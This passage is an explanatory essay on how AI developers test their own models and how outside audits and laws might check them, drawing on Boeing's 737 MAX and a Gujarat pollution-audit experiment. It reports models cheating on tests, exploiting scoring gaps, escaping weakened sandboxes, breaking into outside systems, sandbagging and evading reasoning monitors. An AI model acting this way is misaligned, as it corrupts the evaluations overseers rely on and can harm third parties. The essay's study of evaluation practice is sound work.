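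The FAA has continued to delegate certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for another three years. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. Those certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so they do not test the assumptions behind the design.

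The MAX now depends less on pilots responding quickly. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event and lets pilots overpower it with the control column. Before the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had airline pilots of varying experience try the new procedures and training in a simulator. This was a better test than Boeing's original one, but because the design had changed, it could not validate the four-second response time for other aircraft. The measurements that Hart's panel cited all pointed to longer times. To settle whether four seconds is realistic, researchers would have to test ordinary airline crews with an unexpected fault and every alert it would cause.

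## AI developers' evaluations of their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models rate the hazards of their own products, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set up in-house evaluation programmes, and much of the testing stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The products are mainly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Many can also work as agents, using software tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions.

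A developer usually reports its evaluation results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers a single model, offered to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.1 and to everyone else, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5.1. Outside testers contributed, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

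### From a threat to a threshold

Anthropic evaluates its models against two levels of threat from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If the main obstacle to new weapons is something other than a shortage of experts, such as materials or laboratory skill, a test of expertise could badly misjudge the danger.

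The testers then need substitute tasks, because nobody can safely ask a model to help build a new pathogen and see whether it works. For CB-2, Anthropic's automated tasks included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package their contents. These tasks are easy to score, but it is hard to check whether skill at them predicts skill at making weapons. A firearms researcher can fire two guns and know which bullet came from which, but no AI developer has one group of models known to be capable of helping create a novel weapon and another known not to be, so nobody can measure how often the evaluation misclassifies a model.

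The result also depends on which version of the model the testers use and what tools they give it. A refusal would hide what the model can do, so Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Even then, a clumsy prompt or a faulty tool can make a capable model look weak. Anthropic ran into this with Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the model's card on an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools rather than to the model's ability.

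Scoring that exercise involved a good deal of guesswork about how people would have done without the model, Mythos 5.2. A comparison group working without it could have measured this directly. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

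Someone also has to decide what score is too high. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Researchers in a drug trial must set their cutoff before testing. If an AI developer doesn't do the same, it can find reasons to set the cutoff just above the latest result.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did reach the range associated with a threshold on another test, which measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but the second would apply equally to a low score. As with inconclusive answers in firearms studies, much depends on how the result is handled. A cautious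 developer would treat the threshold as crossed until it had a better test.

Anthropic also decides what goes into the card. It included some unflattering results. For example, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness to read files it should not have reached. Publishing these results is to Anthropic's credit, but a reader cannot tell what it left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

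### When the model supplies the ratings

The Mythos 5.1 card includes a section on the model's welfare, meaning whether it has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic ran automated interviews in which the model rated its sentiment about its circumstances, and concluded that the model viewed them mildly positively. The ratings were highly consistent across interviews, but a model that had learned in training to give cheerful answers would also give them every time. The model often noted this itself, and its most frequent concern in the interviews was that its reports about itself might not be valid.

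Anthropic also had Claude review the alignment assessment, the part of the card that deals with unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a similar review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. A model can read a long document quickly and may well find mistakes in it. But Anthropic trained Claude, and these reviews are partly about whether Anthropic's training worked. If training had given Anthropic's models a hidden bias, Claude might share it.

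### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic also tries to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research, because faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. The company said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the same question. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks,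 and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, AI alone would have made progress about 2.4 times as fast. The evidence is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement being either true or false.

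Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. An individual's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress, but the difference is a good reason not to base a threshold on employees' estimates.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

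### What the benchmark audits found

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, all based on real repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code without seeing the tests that will check it. It solves the problem if the changed code passes all the tests. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older set and discarding the bad ones. OpenAI tracks progress on such tasks as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its danger thresholds.

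OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark still contained many bad problems. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one problem, any solution without a function called `get_annotation` failed, although the description never gave that name. In another, the tests covered three faults in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one.

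The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which its model had often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the 500 in the benchmark, but nobody gave the 362 unaudited problems the same scrutiny.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

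A test can understate a model's ability by rejecting correct solutions, or overstate it when the model has memorised the answers. These errors won't cancel out neatly, and safety evaluators should worry more about rejected correct solutions because they can hide a dangerous ability.

OpenAI had mixed interests in this audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and flawed problems were a more flattering explanation for the slow progress than limits in the models. But the findings are more believable because OpenAI was also criticising a benchmark it had built itself, and the evidence of memorised answers cast doubt on its own scores.

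OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers looked closely only at the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

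The top score looks suspicious in light of the audit. The engineers thought about 9 percent of the tasks were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. That leaves roughly 25 percent that were unfair to the model in some other way, so a model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements should have scored no more than about 75 percent, but the best model scored 80.3. Some models may be good at guessing what a programmer would have done, or they may have copied the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

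Artificial Analysis depends on readers trusting its rankings, so it had a reason to look for that kind of copying. OpenAI's interest was again mixed, since it had to withdraw its own advice about a benchmark on which scores were approaching the maximum. The Mythos 5.1 card also includes SWE-bench Pro, but under general capability results rather than tests for catastrophic risk.

Benchmarks can also have wrong answers or badly posed questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026 Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which together make up 42 percent of the original 350, according to the change log in *FrontierMath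 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Epoch was correcting its own benchmark, and doing so somewhat hurt its reputation. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which is used to evaluate OpenAI's models, and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has published only 12 of the remaining problems, because models might learn the answers to published problems in training. As a result, most mathematicians who could spot a mistake in the unpublished problems will never see them.

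Even a benchmark without errors may not measure what its users think it does. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or approach the subject gradually. Anthropic's own cards report differences that a single refusal rate would have hidden. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than its predecessor on single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

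### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different estimates (METR, 2026). A time horizon of 11 hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 11 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

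| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five working years. Counting them as failures gives a customer a rough idea of how much work to expect from the model without cheating. But it may mislead an evaluator concerned about danger, because breaking into a hidden test suite demonstrates a skill that could do harm elsewhere.

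METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it did not come from METR's own test. METR had little to gain by announcing that its test had failed, although it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post.

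Models differ so much in how often they exploit gaps in a test's scoring that the same score can mean different things. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured this in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

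### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently than in ordinary use. Firearms examiners in Houston gave more inconclusive answers on mock cases they recognised as tests. Similarly, a model that recognises a safety test might refuse a request it would otherwise carry out. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

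Developers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and by this evidence it appears to be growing. In a card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict what the models will do in real use.

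One of Anthropic's tests of its own models shows how a model's awareness of being watched can make results hard to interpret. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, a model could solve the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The lower rate could mean that Mythos 5.2 is much better behaved or that it noticed more often that it was being watched.

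Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 would behave just as badly but stays in the sandbox whenever it suspects one. Mythos 5.2 would then have to suspect a test in about 85 percent of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 21 percent to 3.1 percent. Some evidence also suggests that the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 scored almost as well, at 3.3 percent, although it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2. But this comparison counts only the suspicions that models voice, and models may be getting better at not voicing them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

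METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught related incidents inside the company. METR says it could be more worried by a future model that misbehaves much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it means that good results no longer count clearly in a developer's favour. To tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, evaluators would need evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's ordinary work or studies of its internal workings.

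An evaluation can also fail because its set-up is less isolated than the testers believe. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from the company's Fable 5 model as "very low". The September card for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and explained that the incidents had made Anthropic less certain. Anthropic found the problem itself and changed its rating in response, but the earlier rating was based on tests that had not revealed the problem.

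### Why developers test in-house

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They can test unfinished versions of a model and fix weaknesses during training, while an outsider who sees only the finished product can do little more than report them. They also have records of how their own staff use the model. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and detected it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Of the evidence in the card, this comes closest to Houston's blind tests, because the model was doing real work. The rate is low, but it could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

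Developers also evaluate their own models because they have the most practice at getting the best performance out of them and at telling a real limit of the model from a failure caused by a broken tool. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, accept that many safety details take an expert to interpret and that governments may lack the necessary skill.

Security is a stronger reason to limit outside access. A helpful-only model will assist with requests that the public version refuses, so each extra person with access adds some risk. Information about how a company trains its models is sensitive too. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show other companies how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic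 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Independent review is also slow compared with the release of new models. Anthropic published cards for Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The National Research Council took about two years to review bullet-lead analysis. A review of that length would describe models that the company had already replaced several times.

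These arguments justify letting a developer run the tests. They give much weaker support for letting it also choose the pass mark and decide afterwards what a bad result means, since neither job requires secret access to the model. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how badly that has gone in other industries. Before running a test, a developer could publish the score that would trigger each threshold, which would answer part of that criticism without showing anyone its code or unreleased models.

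## Outside checks on AI developers, and who pays the checker

AI developers let outsiders examine their models, but they usually choose the examiners and sometimes pay them. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the factories' auditors.

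### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Under the old system, the plant hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to both the plant and the regulator. To discourage firms from getting too close to the plants they audited, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

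The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
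- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at plants still on the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5 percent.

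Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned their true emissions.

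The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business even if someone repeated their readings. And a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

### What carries over to AI

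Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff care a great deal about safety, and nobody has shown that they invent results. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back can be lenient without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or softening a sentence in the report. The Gujarat results give good reason to take this pressure seriously, because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed.

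Repeat measurement could work even better in AI, because a developer can store a fixed version of a model for a second team to test, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But the two teams in Gujarat were measuring something physical, by the same standard procedures. Two AI evaluators who use the same bad test of whether a model could help to make a weapon may agree and both be wrong, as two FBI chemists could have been about a pair of bullets. The Gujarat reforms can make auditors report honestly, but they can't show that a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure.

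AI evaluation also differs from the Gujarat experiment in the number of auditors and the regulator's powers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of groups can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so assigning them at random would be harder. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants, whereas most outside checks on AI happen only because the developer agrees to them.

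### What outsiders can see today

| Type of check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | How long it lasts | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through an interface | The developer, if it grants special access | The developer or the evaluator | The model's answers, sometimes with filters relaxed | Often very short | The developer can veto confidential details |
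| Review of methods and records | The developer | The developer or the evaluator | Internal documents and transcripts | Six days on site in one case | The reviewers, after the developer's redactions |
| Government institutes | The developer decides whether to take part | Taxpayers | Whatever the agreement allows | Up to 30 days under the US plan | No public rule in the US plan |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture; other funding was unsettled in October 2026 | Unreleased models, training data and some staff | Six weeks to four months in two OpenAI agreements | The evaluator, within limits set by contract |

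Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers sometimes give evaluators special access to assess a system before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as protection against blind spots. But evaluators can only find problems in the parts of a system they can examine. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports that developers withhold details of their models and demand results at very short notice.

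In August 2025, the rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's public models with some safety filters relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, though some of OpenAI's helped more readily with drug synthesis and biological weapons, and two of Anthropic's refused up to 70 percent of questions they were unsure about. A competitor has something to gain from finding faults, so this is closer to adversarial challenge than a commissioned audit is. But each company knew the other was testing its models in return, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the evaluations.

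Evaluators can also keep their questions secret from the developer. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on one such arrangement, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secrecy makes cheating harder but also hides mistakes, as it does with FrontierMath's unpublished problems.

Reviewers who examine a developer's methods and records see more, but they depend on the developer to provide the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after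 they had pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the two nonprofits' report. The nonprofits also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. This shows how a developer can influence a report without paying for it.

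Government institutes don't depend on AI developers for money, but they still need developers' permission to test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026.

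TNW reports that the White House replaced a planned mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day window. According to Semafor, officials also told companies that the government would not publish the framework for these reviews. Some firms may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Outside scientists also can't criticise the government's criteria, even though the body involved is meant to set standards.

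### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. An evaluator who could follow a model through training might see problems that no test of the finished model would reveal.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. In an open letter, evaluators say that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture does, since it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, except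 that the auditor has even more business to lose.

The two developers and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

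On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, whose terms Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
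- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Apollo's publication terms are better than the October reports suggested. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

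Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI concedes that METR had proposed a broader study of misaligned behaviour. The limited scope is the most worrying part, because an evaluator can be completely honest and still answer only the question it was allowed to ask. Boeing's simulator tests were similarly informative about the stabiliser but didn't examine how pilots would cope with the other alarms.

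Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the firings may well make other employees more cautious when answering evaluators' questions.

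### Four levels of assurance

An audit can count as "independent" whether the auditors read a developer's summary or inspected its servers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. That month Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI to promote independent audits.

AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) describes the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but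 Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model.

OpenAI's November agreements offer some of AAL-2's access but not its breadth. The assurance levels mostly measure how far an auditor can trust the evidence she receives. For example, an auditor with complete access to the FBI's bullet-lead laboratory could have ruled out deception without learning how often the method produced false matches. Brundage and colleagues say separately that auditors must protect the validity of their tests. Readers could easily misread a high assurance level if the audit did not also report the evidence that its tests were valid.

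### What the laws require

American lawmakers have mostly turned to independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the measures, as of October 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | Requirements for methods or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Sets up state designation of IVOs, which would-be IVOs must obtain by 2028; no developer has to use one | IVOs must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
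| California AB 1405 (enacted) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large developers of advanced AI must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Creates a pilot with up to five IVOs, which companies may choose to use | IVOs assess systems against risk standards set by the state |
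| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Provides for audits of frontier models twice a year by IVOs that CAISI licenses | A licence from CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Would make very large developers undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses | CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards |

Sources conflict on whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill failed, and describes a version that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state enacted the bill in September 2026.

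Among the enacted laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo an audit. Its effect will depend largely on whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as financially independent. The two California laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to use one.

None of these measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, requires proof that an evaluation method works. Requiring "documented methods" sets a low standard. The university laboratory in Chicago had written procedures, which an accrediting body checked, and still reported delta-8 THC as delta-9. The federal bill could end up stricter if CAISI's standards call for validation, but Congress would leave that decision to the agency.

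This omission matters most in Connecticut, where a company that passes an IVO's assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. If the assessment relied on an unvalidated test, a judge or jury might give it too much weight, as many judges and juries did with forensic evidence.

Supporters of the federal bill compare it with safety rules elsewhere. In Fortune (2026), two advocates of the IVO model wrote that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not decide alone whether the aircraft was ready. That is true, but the comparison makes outside approval sound more reliable than it was for the 737 MAX, since the FAA shared Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots.

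### Validating the method separately

Kalkar and colleagues think IVOs can't solve the validity problem alone, because even a skilled evaluator may be using an unsound method. They want separate validation institutions, such as university laboratories, standards bodies or measurement institutes like NIST, to test the evaluation methods and publish their protocols and findings so that others could repeat the work. An IVO would have to justify its choice of method to the body that designated it, and say openly when no reliable method existed for a question.

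They draw partly on forensic science, where PCAST asked for much the same thing. They also cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. AI evaluators often lack anything similar. A validation institution could partly fill this gap by training some models with a hidden fault and others without it, then measuring how often evaluators could tell them apart. That would give a real error rate, but only for faults like the planted ones.

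Their proposal would also change who pays. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the IVO and pay it as it completed agreed stages of work. A developer could object to an assigned IVO because of a conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid the problem with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

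This is close to the Gujarat system, and part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. But the fund would not reward accuracy directly. In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements showed which auditors were accurate, whereas an AI evaluator's accuracy is harder to score until somebody has validated the test. Validation would therefore also help fix the incentives. In the meantime, Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping known test cases into evaluators' ordinary work, as Houston does with its firearms examiners.

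Several of the paper's writers belong to evaluation organisations, which would gain work from a larger system. They also want IVOs to look beyond catastrophic risk to everyday uses such as screening job applicants. That is sensible for the people those systems affect, and it might make validation easier, because researchers can check everyday mistakes against what happened. But most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

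### The insurance alternative

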